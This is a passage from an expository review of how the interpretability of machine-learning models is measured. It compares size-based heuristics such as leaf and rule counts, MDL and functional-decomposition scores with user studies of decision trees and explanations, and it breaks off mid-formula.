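Here c(r) is the share of training cases that rule r classifies, and N(r) is the number of conditions that lead to that classification. In a rule list, a case reaches the third rule only if the first two don't apply, so N(r) includes the conditions of all the earlier rules.

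In the iris example, the tree applies one test to the 50 Setosas, two to the 46 other flowers with petals longer than 4.95 centimetres, and three to the remaining 54. The rule list has one condition for the Setosas and three for the other 100 flowers.

| | Iris tree | Iris rule list |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves or rules | 4 | 3 |
| Different tests | 3 | 3 |
| Average number of conditions per flower | 2.03 | 2.33 |

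The list has fewer rules but a higher average number of conditions. That average depends on how we count the "or" in the list's second rule. A reader who sees that a petal is longer than 4.95 centimetres doesn't need to measure its width. If we count only the conditions this reader checks, the list's average is also 2.03.

The 2024 paper concludes that CREP is an appropriate metric partly because it gives poor scores to rule sets that the authors had found hard to read. This is a sensible first check, but it isn't independent validation, because the only readers were the people who proposed the metric.

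Counts also don't reflect what the conditions mean. If we replaced "petal length" with "attribute 3" throughout the iris tree, every count would stay the same. In a rule set for German credit data, one condition compares the credit amount with 10,841.5, and the paper says it is difficult to understand why the program chose that value. A condition on whether the applicant has a checking account is much clearer, but each counts as one condition. Bibal and Frénay, following Freitas, say that heuristics deal with syntactic, not semantic, interpretability.

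### Is seven the limit?

A count can show that one tree is smaller than another, but not how small a tree must be to be interpretable. To set a limit, some researchers have used a famous result about memory, "seven, plus or minus two". Bibal and Frénay mention a proposal by Weihs and Sondhauss to allow a model at most seven dimensions.

The number comes from *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (1956), in which the psychologist George Miller reviewed experiments on several abilities. One was *absolute judgement*, in which people hear a single tone, for example, and say which of a set of tones it is. They can reliably distinguish about seven categories. Another was *immediate memory*, in which people hear a list and repeat it. They can manage about seven items.

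George Miller warned that it was "a fundamental mistake" to treat these as signs of a single underlying limit. Absolute judgement is limited by the amount of information, and memory by the number of items. Seven decimal digits contain about 23 bits, and a word drawn at random from a list of 1,000 contains about 10. If memory could hold only a fixed amount of information, people who can repeat seven digits would remember only two or three such words, but they remembered about five. Miller suspected that the recurrence of seven was only a coincidence.

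The items in memory are also *chunks*, units that a person has learned to treat as a whole, and a chunk can be very large. Sidney Smith, another psychologist, practised grouping binary digits and renaming each group until he could repeat about 40 digits without error. So even if people can hold only seven chunks, they may be able to hold more than seven conditions. A plant pathologist may remember the three conditions for charcoal rot as a single familiar picture, while someone else may have to remember them as three separate facts.

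The limit of seven dimensions has even less support. George Miller suspected that people can perceive only a limited number of dimensions at once, but he guessed the limit was about ten and said he had no objective evidence for it.

Psychologists have since revised the memory limit too. According to *Expanded taxonomies of human memory* (2025), Nelson Cowan lowered the estimate to four chunks, plus or minus one. *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes* (2026) describes an experiment by Chen and Cowan in which people who could not silently rehearse a list recalled about three chunks, whatever their size. *Modelling Working Memory Capacity* (2024) asks in its subtitle whether the magical number is four, seven, or dependent on what one counts. Anyone who based a limit for decision trees on this research would have had to cut it roughly in half, even though the way people read trees had not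 changed.

A more basic problem is that these experiments tested how well people remembered a list they could no longer see. Someone reading a decision tree usually has it in front of them, and can follow one path without remembering the others. Memory matters more if people should be able to evaluate a classifier in their heads, as Feng and Michie require, but even then the limit would apply to what a person has to hold in mind at once, which can be much less than the whole model.

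It is better to base a limit on what the intended users already manage. *Interpretable Machine Learning Models for the Digital Clock Drawing Test* (2016) concerns a test of mental functioning in which people draw a clock. The researchers asked clinicians for guidelines and looked at their existing manual scoring systems, which had 8 to 15 rules on average, with one or two features in each. They therefore focused on models with fewer than 20 features. This limit is based on the intended users doing a similar task, though it doesn't prove that they would understand a new model of that size.

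### Measuring a model in bits

*Minimum description length* (MDL) counts bits instead of parts. We imagine sending someone a model, then a list of corrections for the training cases it gets wrong. The best model is the one with the smallest total, and the bits needed for the model alone measure its complexity. Bibal and Frénay point out that the result depends on the coding scheme for the model's parameters. This makes the measure specific to one type of model, so it isn't suited to comparing a tree with a linear model, even though both can be written in bits.

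A simple code for the iris models shows why. The tree needs one bit per node to mark it as a test or a leaf, one bit per test to specify which petal measurement it uses, and two bits per leaf to specify the variety. That makes 7 + 3 + 8 = 18 bits, plus three thresholds. A linear model that divides the chart into three regions with two straight lines needs two bits per region to specify the variety, or 6 bits in all, plus two numbers for each line.

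| Bits for each number | Tree | Two lines |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 18 + 24 = 42 | 6 + 32 = 38 |
| 16 | 18 + 48 = 66 | 6 + 64 = 70 |

The lines are simpler than the tree if we write each number with 8 bits, and the tree is simpler if we use 16. But storing the numbers more precisely wouldn't make the tree easier to follow.

The score also depends on how we divide up the model. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) gives the example of a small classifier with 64 input features and four classes. The classifier's "representation complexity" is 2,096 when the paper treats it as a single block of weights, and falls to 1,824 and then 1,744 as the paper breaks it into parts. Comparing these scores is useful for finding a concise description of one classifier. But if a researcher reported 2,096 for one classifier and 1,744 for another, the difference might only reflect how the researcher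 divided them.

### Can one score cover every type of model?

Nobody can count the nodes of an SVM, since it has none. Backhaus and Seiffert (2014), in *Classification in High-Dimensional Spectral Data*, compared several types of classifier on data from hyperspectral cameras and Raman spectroscopy, in which each case is a long series of light measurements. As Bibal and Frénay describe it, they gave each type one point for each of these criteria it met:

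- the model can select features from the input
- it provides typical data points for each class
- its parameters directly contain information about the boundary between classes

An SVM scores 1 out of 3. It gets the point for the boundary because it stores the support vectors and the kernel. This is rather generous, since the criterion only requires the information to be there, and few people could picture a boundary from hundreds of support vectors. Every SVM gets the same score, whether it has four support vectors or 4,000. Bibal and Frénay note that the criteria can rank different types of model but can't compare two models of the same type, which node counts can do.

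Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl (2019), in *Quantifying Model Complexity via Functional Decomposition for Better Post-Hoc Interpretability*, avoid the model's internal parts altogether. They treat any model as a function f from features to a prediction and split it into a sum:

f(x) = constant + effects of single features + effects of combinations of features

For example, a model might add €20,000 to the predicted price of a house for a garden and €30,000 for a central location. If it adds another €50,000 for houses with both, the last part is an interaction, because the value of the garden depends on the location. Molnar and colleagues propose three measures based on this idea:

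- The *number of features* is how many features affect the prediction.
- *Main effect complexity* is how many straight segments it takes, on average, to approximate the curve that shows the effect of each feature.
- *Interaction strength* is the share of the variance in the predictions that the effects of single features can't account for.

A linear model without interaction terms has a main effect complexity of 1 and an interaction strength of 0, however many features it has. The same measures work for an SVM or a neural network, because computing them only requires changing the inputs and observing the predictions.

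These measures can compare different types of model, but Molnar and colleagues designed them for post-hoc interpretation, in which a separate tool summarises a finished model. They argued that these summaries can be misleading if the model is too complex, so a low score is a sign that a model is easy to summarise. An SVM with few interactions can get a low score even though nobody can follow its workings, so the measures are closer to measuring explainability than interpretability. They also can't distinguish between two representations of one model, such as the iris tree and rule list.

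*Multi-Objective Optimization of Performance and Interpretability of Tabular Supervised Machine Learning Models* (Schneider, Bischl and Thomas, 2023) uses similar measures: the share of available features that the model uses, the share of feature pairs that interact, and the share of features with a non-monotone effect, meaning that raising the feature sometimes raises the prediction and sometimes lowers it.

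The lender's rule list with the wrong sign does very well on these measures. If the lender has ten attributes for each applicant, the list scores 0.2 for using two of them and about 0.02 for having one interaction among 45 possible pairs. The third score is a perfect 0 because both features have monotone effects, even though the list absurdly treats missing more payments as something that can only help an applicant. Schneider and colleagues acknowledge that a model with low scores can still be complex and not interpretable in itself, though they reasonably expect it to be much easier to interpret than one with high scores.

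In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020), Barceló, Monet and colleagues compared classes of models by how hard it is for a computer to answer questions about why a model classified a particular input as it did. They counted one class as more interpretable than another if these questions were easier to answer for its models. Under standard assumptions in computer science, they proved that linear and tree-based models are more interpretable than neural networks in this sense. They found no clear order between linear models and trees, because the result depended on the question.

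These results agree with the usual division into white and black boxes without relying on anyone's intuition about which models are simple. But a task that is easy for a computer can be impractical for a person. A program can trace a case through a tree of 5,000 nodes almost instantly, and comparing classes of models does not distinguish that tree from one with five nodes.

### What researchers count now

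Size is still a standard measure. In *Unifying VXAI*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) reviewed 362 publications on automatic ways to evaluate explanations and grouped their measures into 41 metrics. They list seven qualities that such metrics assess, including parsimony. Automatic metrics are popular because they give objective numbers without the time and cost of experiments on people, but Dembinsky and colleagues call user studies the gold standard for judging whether explanations help people.

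The online version of their framework, hosted by DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, lists several meanings of "size". The size of a tree can be its depth or its number of nodes or leaves. For an explanation that lists influential features, size can be the number of features above some threshold, or the entropy, which is lower when a few features account for most of the influence. Researchers can measure a verbal explanation by its number of words or sentences, and any explanation by its file size in bytes. They can also report size for one case or for the whole model, and as an average, a total or a maximum, so the sizes reported in two papers may not be comparable.

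Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, were more careful about such comparisons. They tested 16 methods on 216 datasets but compared model sizes only within a family, because they decided there was no consistent and objective way to compare interpretability across families. They measured size by counting coefficients with an absolute value of at least 0.000001 in linear models and nodes in trees.

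Among the linear models, LASSO, which pushes unhelpful weights to zero, produced smaller models than ordinary linear regression. Adding squares and products of the attributes made the models much larger but usually improved their predictions. Among the trees, GOSDT, which searches for the best small tree instead of adding one test at a time, produced trees with considerably fewer nodes than the standard method. Its accuracy was only slightly lower, but it took about 100 times as long to train.

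The comparison of trees is more convincing because a node means much the same thing in both trees, whereas coefficients are less uniform. Billa and colleagues gave each value of a categorical attribute its own column, as is common, so occupation can add ten coefficients to a linear model while age adds only one. A person might well think of each as a single factor. Counting coefficients is fair for comparing two models with the same columns, but not for comparing a model of occupations with a model of ages.

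### What happens when a program optimises the score

According to Bibal and Frénay, the main advantage of heuristics over surveys is that a learning program can use them to look for models that are both small and accurate. Usually no single model is best on both, so the program returns the *Pareto front*, the set of models that can't be improved on one score without getting worse on the other. A person then chooses among them.

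*Multi-Objective Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (2022) describes how Molnar and colleagues used their measures in an automated search among SVMs, combinations of decision trees and other models for low error and low complexity. Schneider and colleagues added choices about features, interactions and monotone effects to the search. In their tests, this search found models that were highly competitive with or better than leading methods on both performance and their interpretability measures.

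Such results show that the search works, but the program optimises only the number it is given. At worst, it can select a trivial model, as Rüping warned. *Why Do Tree Ensemble Approximators Not Outperform the Recursive-Rule eXtraction Algorithm?* treated halving the number of rules as equivalent to a gain of four points in a measure of predictive performance. It had to exclude rule sets with only one rule, because a single rule gives every case the same class. On problems with more than two classes, the same formula sometimes selected rule sets that had no rule for one of the classes.

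Complexity can also move to a part of the model that the score doesn't cover. In the same experiments, the program selected models for having few rules, and the RuleCOSI+ method had the fewest on many of the ten datasets. But it produced rule lists, and it used more conditions per case on average than the other methods. On data about a bank's marketing, its rule for one class was only that neither of the other two rules applied. Another method, Re-RX with J48graft, had slightly more rules than most of the other methods but a much lower average number of conditions. Choosing by the number of rules alone would have given the wrong method for a reader who wants to follow individual decisions.

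A limit on the number of features can have the same weakness. *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) describes a learning method with a limit K on the features it keeps. Its three families of features are original attributes, patterns that a program has found in the data, and combinations of two attributes. By default the limit applies to each family separately, so K = 10 allows up to 30 features, while a stricter setting allows 10 in total. Under either setting, a combination of two attributes counts as one feature, just as a single attribute does, although the reader has to understand both attributes and how they combine.

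Optimising for small size can also unintentionally reduce accuracy. Billa and colleagues tested symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits the data. It did very well on small datasets but fell behind other methods on larger ones. Giving it more time didn't help, and its formulas stayed remarkably small. They suggest that the method penalised complexity so heavily that it missed finer patterns the additional data could have supported.

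Finally, a program that minimises the number of features does not favour a clear feature over an obscure one that predicts equally well. Under the clinicians' guidelines in *Interpretable Machine Learning Models for the Digital Clock Drawing Test*, if several features were about equally useful, the model should use the most understandable one, and features that a clinician could check by eye should have priority. The researchers therefore assembled a separate set of the simplest features. The program could search this set automatically, but only after people had judged which features were easy to understand.

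## How can interpretability be measured with users?

Counting a model's nodes or rules can't show whether anyone understands it, so researchers have to ask people. Bibal and Frénay point out that people always judge a representation of the model, such as a tree diagram or a printed list of rules, rather than the model itself.

### Can people compare models at all?

Bibal and Frénay suggest that we may only be able to compare the interpretability of representations, not of the models themselves. They add that one could go further and compare only visualisations, because the same representation can be clear or unreadable depending on how someone draws it.

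Piltaver and colleagues tried out a survey on 18 students and teaching assistants at the University of Rijeka. Participants looked at pairs of decision trees and rated the difference in comprehensibility from 1 (none) to 4 (one tree is much more comprehensible). In most pairs, the two trees had the same content.

| Difference between the two trees | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Diagram or plain text | 3.72 |
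| Four leaves or ten, in the same style | 2.89 |
| Meaningful names or names such as "Attribute 12" | 2.44 |
| Order of the branches | 1.89 |
| Drawn by Orange or by Weka, two data-mining programs | 1.83 |

Participants found plain text far harder than a diagram, and this mattered more to them than whether a tree had four leaves or ten. A study that showed one model as a diagram and another as text could easily rank the less interpretable model first.

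However, people can compare models, and not only their representations, if researchers keep the representation constant. The trees with four and ten leaves were in the same style, so the difference in their ratings must have come from the trees themselves. Keeping the representation constant is harder with different types of model. Researchers can rewrite a tree as rules and compare it with another set of rules, but they can't rewrite an SVM as rules without changing some of its predictions.

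A model's representation also affects users' performance. Piltaver and colleagues report that inexperienced participants in Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues' *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (2011) answered questions faster, more accurately and more confidently with decision tables than with trees or rules. Bibal and Frénay adopt Weihs and Sondhauss's advice to find the representation that best suits the intended users, then choose the most accurate model that can take that form.

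The user-based approach produces numbers, such as error rates and answer times, so Bibal and Frénay can't be literally right when they also write that it does not allow researchers to quantify interpretability. Their point makes more sense as one about automation, since a learning program can't get feedback from people during its search.

### Six tasks for readers of a tree

Piltaver and colleagues considered interviewing people about a tree, but decided that this would take too long and that a question about a tree might help the respondent to understand it. They chose six tasks instead. Most of their questions concern trees that classify animals, and their basic tree works like this:

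- gives milk: mammal
- otherwise, has feathers: bird
- otherwise, has fins: fish
- otherwise, has a backbone: amphibian if aquatic, reptile if not
- otherwise: insect if it can fly, mollusc if not

| Task | Example question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Classify | How does the tree classify an animal that has hair, four legs and a backbone and gives milk? | Mammal |
| Explain | What would have to change about a fish, and what would have to stay the same, for the tree to call it an amphibian? | The fins must go; milk, feathers, backbone and aquatic must stay the same |
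| Validate | Does the tree agree that reptiles are aquatic and have no feathers? | No |
| Discover | Which property is unusual for a mammal? | Laying eggs |
| Rate | How easy is this tree to comprehend? | An opinion on a five-level scale |
| Compare | Which of these two trees is more comprehensible, and by how much? | An opinion |

The discover task needs a tree that shows how many animals of a class reach each node. In one such tree, 40 of the 41 mammals go down the branch for animals that don't lay eggs, and one goes down the other. The scale for the rating task describes each level. For example, a tree is "very easy to comprehend" only if the respondent could remember it and explain it to someone without looking at it.

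The tasks produce data on errors, times and opinions. In the trial by Piltaver and colleagues, participants also rated the difficulty of each question from 1 (very easy) to 5 (very difficult) after answering it.

| Task | Correct answers | Average time | Average difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify | 98.1% | 16.7 seconds | 1.63 |
| Explain | 92.0% | 24.7 seconds | 2.02 |
| Validate | 96.4% | 14.9 seconds | 1.95 |
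| Discover | 62.5% | 28.6 seconds | 2.53 |

Participants made so few mistakes in the classify task that error rates could hardly distinguish one tree from another. Answer time is a more sensitive measure, but it includes the time spent using the web page as well as thinking. The explain task required up to six menu selections, which took about 1 to 2.5 seconds each, so a fair comparison of answer times has to allow for them.

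### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, distinguish three levels of evaluation by who takes part and what they do:

- In *application-grounded* evaluation, experts do the real task or a shortened version of it. If a model should help doctors to diagnose a disease, doctors use it to make diagnoses.
- In *human-grounded* evaluation, people do a simpler task that keeps the essence of the real one. They can be members of the public, who are cheaper and easier to recruit than doctors.
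- In *functionally grounded* evaluation, nobody takes part, and a formal score such as sparsity serves as a proxy.

Functionally grounded evaluation corresponds to Bibal and Frénay's heuristics, and the other two levels split their user-based approach in two. The tasks of Piltaver and colleagues are human-grounded, and some match examples that Doshi-Velez and Kim give under other names. The classify task is a "forward simulation", in which a person predicts what the model will do. The explain task is a "counterfactual simulation", in which a person works out what would change the model's answer.

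Some studies don't fit neatly into any level. The neurologists who rated rules for detecting dementia were the right experts, but they only said how willing they would be to follow the rules and didn't use them to screen patients.

Doshi-Velez and Kim think functionally grounded evaluation is most appropriate after experiments with people have validated the proxy. They also allow it when a method is immature or when experiments with people would be unethical. By this standard, most early papers that reported smaller decision trees as more comprehensible used size as a proxy too soon.

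Even these terms have shifted in meaning. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey of methods for explaining language-processing networks, adopts the three levels but describes functionally grounded evaluation as a check of how well an explanation reflects the model, which is fidelity rather than ease of understanding. The survey also reports that researchers in its field rarely did application-grounded evaluation because it takes a lot of time and covers only one application.

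A simplified task is useful only if its results also hold for the real one. To learn when they do, Doshi-Velez and Kim imagine a large table with a row for each real task, a column for each method, and people's performance in the cells. Patterns in the table might show, for example, that a nurse at a bedside and a moderator checking a social media post need similar explanations because both have to decide quickly about a single case. Filling in the table would be expensive, since every cell requires an experiment in a real application.

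### What to measure, with whom, and how

In *User-Based Experiment Guidelines for Measuring Interpretability in Machine Learning*, Bibal, Dumas and Frénay (2019) borrow from research on human-computer interaction and ask experimenters to answer three questions.

A team that wants a general impression of one model can watch a few people use it and take notes. To test a specific claim, the team should state the claim, identify the real task, choose that task or a suitable simplification of it, and recruit enough people for a statistical test.

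Participants should resemble the people who will do the real task, since a plot that a data scientist reads easily may mean little to a clinician. Online workers are acceptable if they meet this requirement. Paterakis and colleagues distinguish between data scientists, data analysts and subject experts, such as clinicians or energy traders.

Bibal and colleagues list three types of metric: errors, time and opinions. A study can use all three. Time is especially useful when there is no correct answer. For example, a clustering model sorts cases into groups that nobody defined in advance, so it may be unclear what counts as a mistake. Researchers can still measure how long people take to understand the groups.

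### Are five users enough?

For a general impression of one model, Bibal and colleagues recommend five users, citing a 1993 result by Nielsen and Landauer that five people can identify 85% of usability problems. Nielsen (2000), in *Why You Only Need to Test with 5 Users*, gives the formula:

problems found = N × (1 − (1 − L)ⁿ)

Here N is the total number of problems, n is the number of users, and L is the share of problems that one user finds. Nielsen sets L to 31%, the average over many projects. Five users then miss 0.69⁵ of the problems, or about 16%. If each user found only 10% of the problems, five users would find just 41%.

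Woolrych and Cockton, in *Why and when five test users aren't enough*, object that the formula rests on unwarranted assumptions about differences between people and uses too optimistic a value for L. Faulkner (2003), in *Beyond the five-user assumption*, tested 60 users and drew random groups from them. Some groups of five found 99% of the problems, while others found only 55%. The worst group of 20 found 95%.

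A more basic difficulty is that the formula applies to finding faults. Nielsen advised people who wanted to improve a website to test it in three rounds of five users, with repairs after each round. The trial survey of animal trees had faults of this kind. In early testing, Piltaver and colleagues noticed that people took much longer over the first question than over later ones, so they added a practice question. The first group of respondents also asked the researchers not to make the survey any longer. A handful of people is enough to reveal such faults, because a fault needs to affect only one of them to be noticed.

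Comparing two models takes more people. Suppose five users choose between two trees that are equally clear. The chance that all five choose the same one is 2 × (1/2)⁵, or about 6%, so even a unanimous vote would miss the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. Nielsen himself recommends 20 users for quantitative studies, and Dix argues in *Are five users enough?* (2011) that the number depends above all on the question.

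Bibal and colleagues restrict the rule to qualitative impressions of a single model, but their examples of what five users might reveal include whether a tree's depth or balance matters for interpretability. These are questions about differences between trees. If five people struggle with one deep tree, their difficulty may suggest that depth is worth investigating, but it can't show that a shallower tree would have been easier.

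### When opinions and performance disagree

Piltaver and colleagues found that the questions people rated as more difficult also tended to take them longer, with strong correlations in all four tasks (0.72 to 0.96). Some of this may come from the wording of the scale, which describes a "very easy" question as one answered in under five seconds. People didn't take this literally, though, because even the quickest question took more than seven seconds on average.

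Ratings matched errors less well. In the explain and validate tasks, people made more mistakes on the questions they rated as harder. In the discover task the relationship was reversed, with a correlation of 0.55 between rated difficulty and correct answers. Some participants misunderstood this task, rated its questions as easy and got almost all of them wrong. Others found everything very difficult. Without these two groups, the correlation fell to 0.14. If the study had asked only for opinions, the participants who misunderstood the task would have been counted among those who found the trees clearest.

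Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested both users' opinions and simplified tasks as ways to evaluate explanations. Participants saw 24 photographs of meals and decided whether fat made up more than a certain share of each meal's nutrients. A simulated AI system, which was right 75% of the time, explained its answers either by showing four photographs of similar meals or by listing the main ingredients it had recognised.

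In one experiment, 183 people did a simplified task, predicting the AI's answer. In another, 65 people did the real task, answering the question themselves with the AI's advice and explanations. Everyone saw both kinds of explanation.

| | Predicting the AI's answer | Deciding with the AI's advice |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred similar meals to ingredients | 62% | 37% |
| Trusted similar meals more | 58% | 35% |
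| Correct when the AI erred, with similar meals | 40% | 63% |
| Correct when the AI erred, with ingredients | 41% | 48% |

People preferred explanations based on similar meals in the simplified task and those based on ingredients in the real one. In the real task, they caught fewer of the AI's mistakes with the ingredient explanations, even though they preferred them. When the AI was right, they did about equally well with both. Buçinca and colleagues repeated the two experiments and got the same main results.

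They suspect the reason is mental effort. People have to study the explanation to predict the AI's answer, but people making their own decisions can skip it and follow the advice. This is plausible, though the tasks differed in other ways too. For example, people who predicted the AI's answer also saw the true fat content of each meal.

In a third study, 11 people did the real task while thinking aloud, and eight of them preferred the similar meals, as participants had in the simplified task. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that talking made participants pay more attention to the explanations. But these participants were also mostly graduate students in a laboratory rather than online workers, so the change in preference may have had another cause.

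Simplified tasks still have some use for measuring interpretability, despite these results. People predicted the AI's answers equally well from both explanations (64% correct), which is reasonable evidence that they understood the system equally well with each. But their scores didn't show which explanation would help them catch mistakes. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend matching the claim to the type of evaluation. On that principle, a team can use the classify task to support a claim that doctors can follow a tree, but needs to test doctors making diagnoses to claim that the tree helps them.

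*Editable Machine Learning Models* proposes a test that falls between a questionnaire and the real job. Participants use an adapted version of working software to read and edit a model's rules. If they change a rule and get a result they didn't expect, they have shown a misunderstanding that a questionnaire might not have covered.

### A comparison of two kinds of plot in 2026

Order and sample size still limit what recent studies can show. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) introduces a new type of model and tests whether people can read its plots. In one example, the model predicts bicycle rentals, where the effect of the hour depends on whether it is a working day. The new model has one curve for working days and another for days off. An established type of model has a single curve for the hour, plus heat maps that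 show how the hour combines with other features.

In an online study, 25 participants answered questions about how the prediction changed with the hour. They got 54% right with the new curves and 34% with the heat maps, a statistically significant difference. They also found the curves easier to use.

Everyone saw the curves first, after instructions and five warm-up questions on a simpler model of the new type. Practice with the bicycle data could have improved people's answers on the heat maps, and tiredness could have worsened them. The warm-up could also have given the curves an advantage. The results don't show how large these effects were. The paper acknowledges the problem. The usual remedy is *counterbalancing*, in which half of the participants start with the heat maps.

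The percentages fit two questions for each type of plot, which makes 50 answers per type. The table shows how many were correct.

| | New curves | Heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| How long the hour takes to lower the prediction by 50 rentals | 10 of 25 | 3 of 25 |
| The other question | 17 of 25 | 14 of 25 |
| 13 participants with advanced or expert knowledge | 17 of 26 | 8 of 26 |
| The other 12 participants | 10 of 24 | 9 of 24 |

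Seven of the ten extra correct answers came from one question, so different questions could have changed the result considerably. Both questions were also about the effect of a single feature, which the new curves are designed to show. A question about the joint effect of two features might have favoured the heat maps.

The paper cites the experts' scores as evidence that the advantage holds even for people used to heat maps. But the same figures imply that the less experienced participants did almost equally well with the curves and the heat maps. With only 12 of these participants, the study can't establish whether the curves help beginners.

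### Practice, prior knowledge and students

People speed up with practice and slow down when they get tired, so Piltaver and colleagues used a *Latin square*, a set of orders in which each question appears once in each position. With three questions, the orders could be ABC, BCA and CAB. Any advantage of coming later is then the same for every question. The six tasks, however, always run from easier to harder, with those asking for opinions near the end so that people have used the trees before they judge them. This fixed order is fine for comparing trees within a task, but people have had more practice by the later tasks.

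Prior knowledge is harder to control. Piltaver and colleagues chose animals because everyone knows something about them and few people have a large advantage. But anyone who reads that an animal has hair and gives milk can answer "mammal" without looking at the tree. Some of the 98.1% of answers that were correct may therefore reflect knowledge of animals. Replacing the attribute names with labels like "Attribute 12" would prevent this but also remove much of what makes a tree understandable.

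A better test would include cases that the tree gets wrong. A flea doesn't produce milk or fly, and it has no feathers, fins or backbone, so the basic tree classifies it as a mollusc. Someone who follows the tree will answer "mollusc", while someone who relies on general knowledge will answer "insect".

Students often stand in for experts because experts are hard to recruit. Bibal and colleagues note that the studies by Allahyari and Lavesson, Huysmans and colleagues, and Piltaver and colleagues all used students. They defend the practice in some cases, because students on the same course have similar backgrounds, so the effect of the model itself is easier to see.

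This defence works best if experts would simply score higher on every model, but it fails if expertise changes which model is easier, as it may have done with the bicycle plots. A study with computer science students can show whether the layout of a medical tree is easy to follow, but not whether its conditions would make sense to a doctor.

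## Do smaller models turn out to be easier to understand?

Several teams have tested people's understanding of smaller and larger models since Pazzani complained in 2000 that nobody had done so. In most of their experiments, people took longer with larger models and rated them harder. But people did not consistently make more mistakes with larger models, and some preferred them.

### The 2011 studies

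In one of the earliest studies, a 2011 survey by Allahyari and Lavesson, students preferred larger models for data on labour negotiations and smaller ones for data on contact lenses. Researchers disagree about what the survey found. Freitas cites it as evidence that people can find larger models more understandable, which fits the labour data, while Piltaver and colleagues cite it as evidence that understandability falls as complexity rises, which fits the contact lens data. Fürnkranz (2017), in *On the Understandability of Rule Learning*, quotes Allahyari and Lavesson's own conclusion that "at least in some cases, understandability is negatively correlated with the complexity" of a model. Piltaver and colleagues are closer to that conclusion, but they leave out "at least in some cases".

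The survey can't show that size caused either preference, because the models came from six learning programs (three that build trees and three that build rules) and could differ in form and attributes as well as size. Allahyari and Lavesson suggested that the larger labour models may have helped students by giving more steps and attributes for each decision, and that complex models are harder to follow for people who know little about the subject. These explanations are plausible, but the students only compared the models and did not have to apply them. The number of students is also uncertain, because Fürnkranz and colleagues give it as 100 and Piltaver and colleagues as 50.

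The other 2011 study, *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule*, by Huysmans and colleagues, tested how well business students with no experience of these formats could classify cases, check whether a model agreed with a statement, and decide whether two models were equivalent. According to Fürnkranz and colleagues, the students answered less accurately, more slowly and less confidently when the models were larger. Huysmans and colleagues concluded that smaller models tend to be more interpretable, although the relationship was weaker in parts of the study. They also proposed that beyond some level of complexity a model has little practical use.

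### Trees with three to eleven leaves

Piltaver and colleagues designed their 2016 survey to vary one property of a tree at a time. It had 98 questions, again about trees that classify animals. The 11 main trees had 3 to 11 leaves, a depth of 2 to 7, and a *branching factor* (the number of branches at each test) of 2 to 4. Of the 69 respondents, 52 answered every question: 26 students, 19 data-mining experts with doctorates, and 7 other computing specialists. The remaining 17 did only the classify task.

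The survey also varied *question depth*, the depth of the deepest leaf someone must reach to answer a question. In the basic animal tree, classifying an animal that gives milk as a mammal takes one test, so the question depth is 1. Classifying a mollusc takes five tests, because the reader has to rule out milk, feathers, fins and a backbone, then check whether the animal can fly.

Question depth affected people more than any other property of the trees. In the classify task, Piltaver and colleagues made 18 comparisons in which question depth increased while the number of leaves and the branching factor stayed the same. People took significantly longer in 13 of them and rated the question significantly harder in 16, but their accuracy did not change. The explain task provides weaker evidence because deeper questions also took more menu selections. Adding leaves also slowed people down, but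 only when the question was not trivial. A trivial question requires only the top of the tree, so people can ignore most of the leaves.

The number of leaves mattered more in the validate and discover tasks, which require people to look at more of the tree. To find an unusual property of mammals, for example, someone has to at least scan the whole tree for places where mammals appear.

Mistakes depended more clearly on the reader's expertise. Experts answered 96% of questions correctly in the explain task and 89% in the discover task, while students answered 83% and 64% correctly. Piltaver and colleagues warn that surveying only students could therefore bias the results, which is a concern for both 2011 studies.

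People answering questions about a tree were also slower and less accurate when they checked a negative statement, such as one about animals without feathers, than a positive one. This effect of wording was larger than the effect of increasing the question depth, the number of leaves or the branching factor.

### How well does size predict people's ratings?

In a separate task, the 52 respondents rated how easy each of the 11 trees was to comprehend as a whole, from 1 (very easy) to 5 (very difficult). Piltaver and colleagues then correlated the average ratings with different measures of tree size. Because the correlations rest on only 11 trees, the table adds approximate 95% intervals, calculated with Fisher's standard method.

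| Measure | Correlation with average difficulty | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Number of leaves | 0.97 | 0.89 to 0.99 |
| Number of nodes | 0.88 | 0.59 to 0.97 |
| Depth | 0.57 | −0.05 to 0.87 |
| Branching factor | 0.17 | −0.48 to 0.70 |

The number of leaves predicted the ratings very well. The result for depth is compatible with anything from almost no relationship to a strong one, and the result for branching factor is even less informative. The intervals also somewhat understate the uncertainty, because the method assumes a random sample of trees and Piltaver and colleagues chose theirs deliberately.

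The 0.97 is a correlation with the average of 52 opinions, so it doesn't show that a count of leaves can predict what one reader will think. Individual ratings were generally within one point of the average, which is a wide range on a five-point scale. Fürnkranz and colleagues note that correlations tend to be larger when based on averages than on individual judgements. They used individual judgements in their experiments on plausibility, which is one reason their correlations look so much weaker.

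Direct comparisons between pairs of trees help to separate the effect of the number of leaves from the effect of depth. Respondents compared trees on a scale from −3 to 3, where 3 meant that one tree was much more comprehensible. They favoured a tree with 4 leaves over one with 10 by an average of 1.92, and more than 90% found the smaller tree more comprehensible. But the average difference was only 0.15 when both trees had nine leaves and three-way tests, and one had a depth of 2 and the other 4. Depth probably correlates with difficulty mainly because deeper trees tend to have more leaves.

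Respondents compared two nine-leaf trees, one with two-way tests and the other with three-way tests. About 42% saw little or no difference. The rest had clear preferences, split about evenly between the two trees. The weak overall correlation for branching factor may therefore hide strong preferences that cancel out.

### Two measures that use the paths through a tree

A count of leaves ignores question depth, the property that affected individual answers most. Piltaver and colleagues therefore proposed two measures that add up the work of reaching each leaf:

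c₁ = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + …

c₂ = w₁b₁ + w₂b₂ + …

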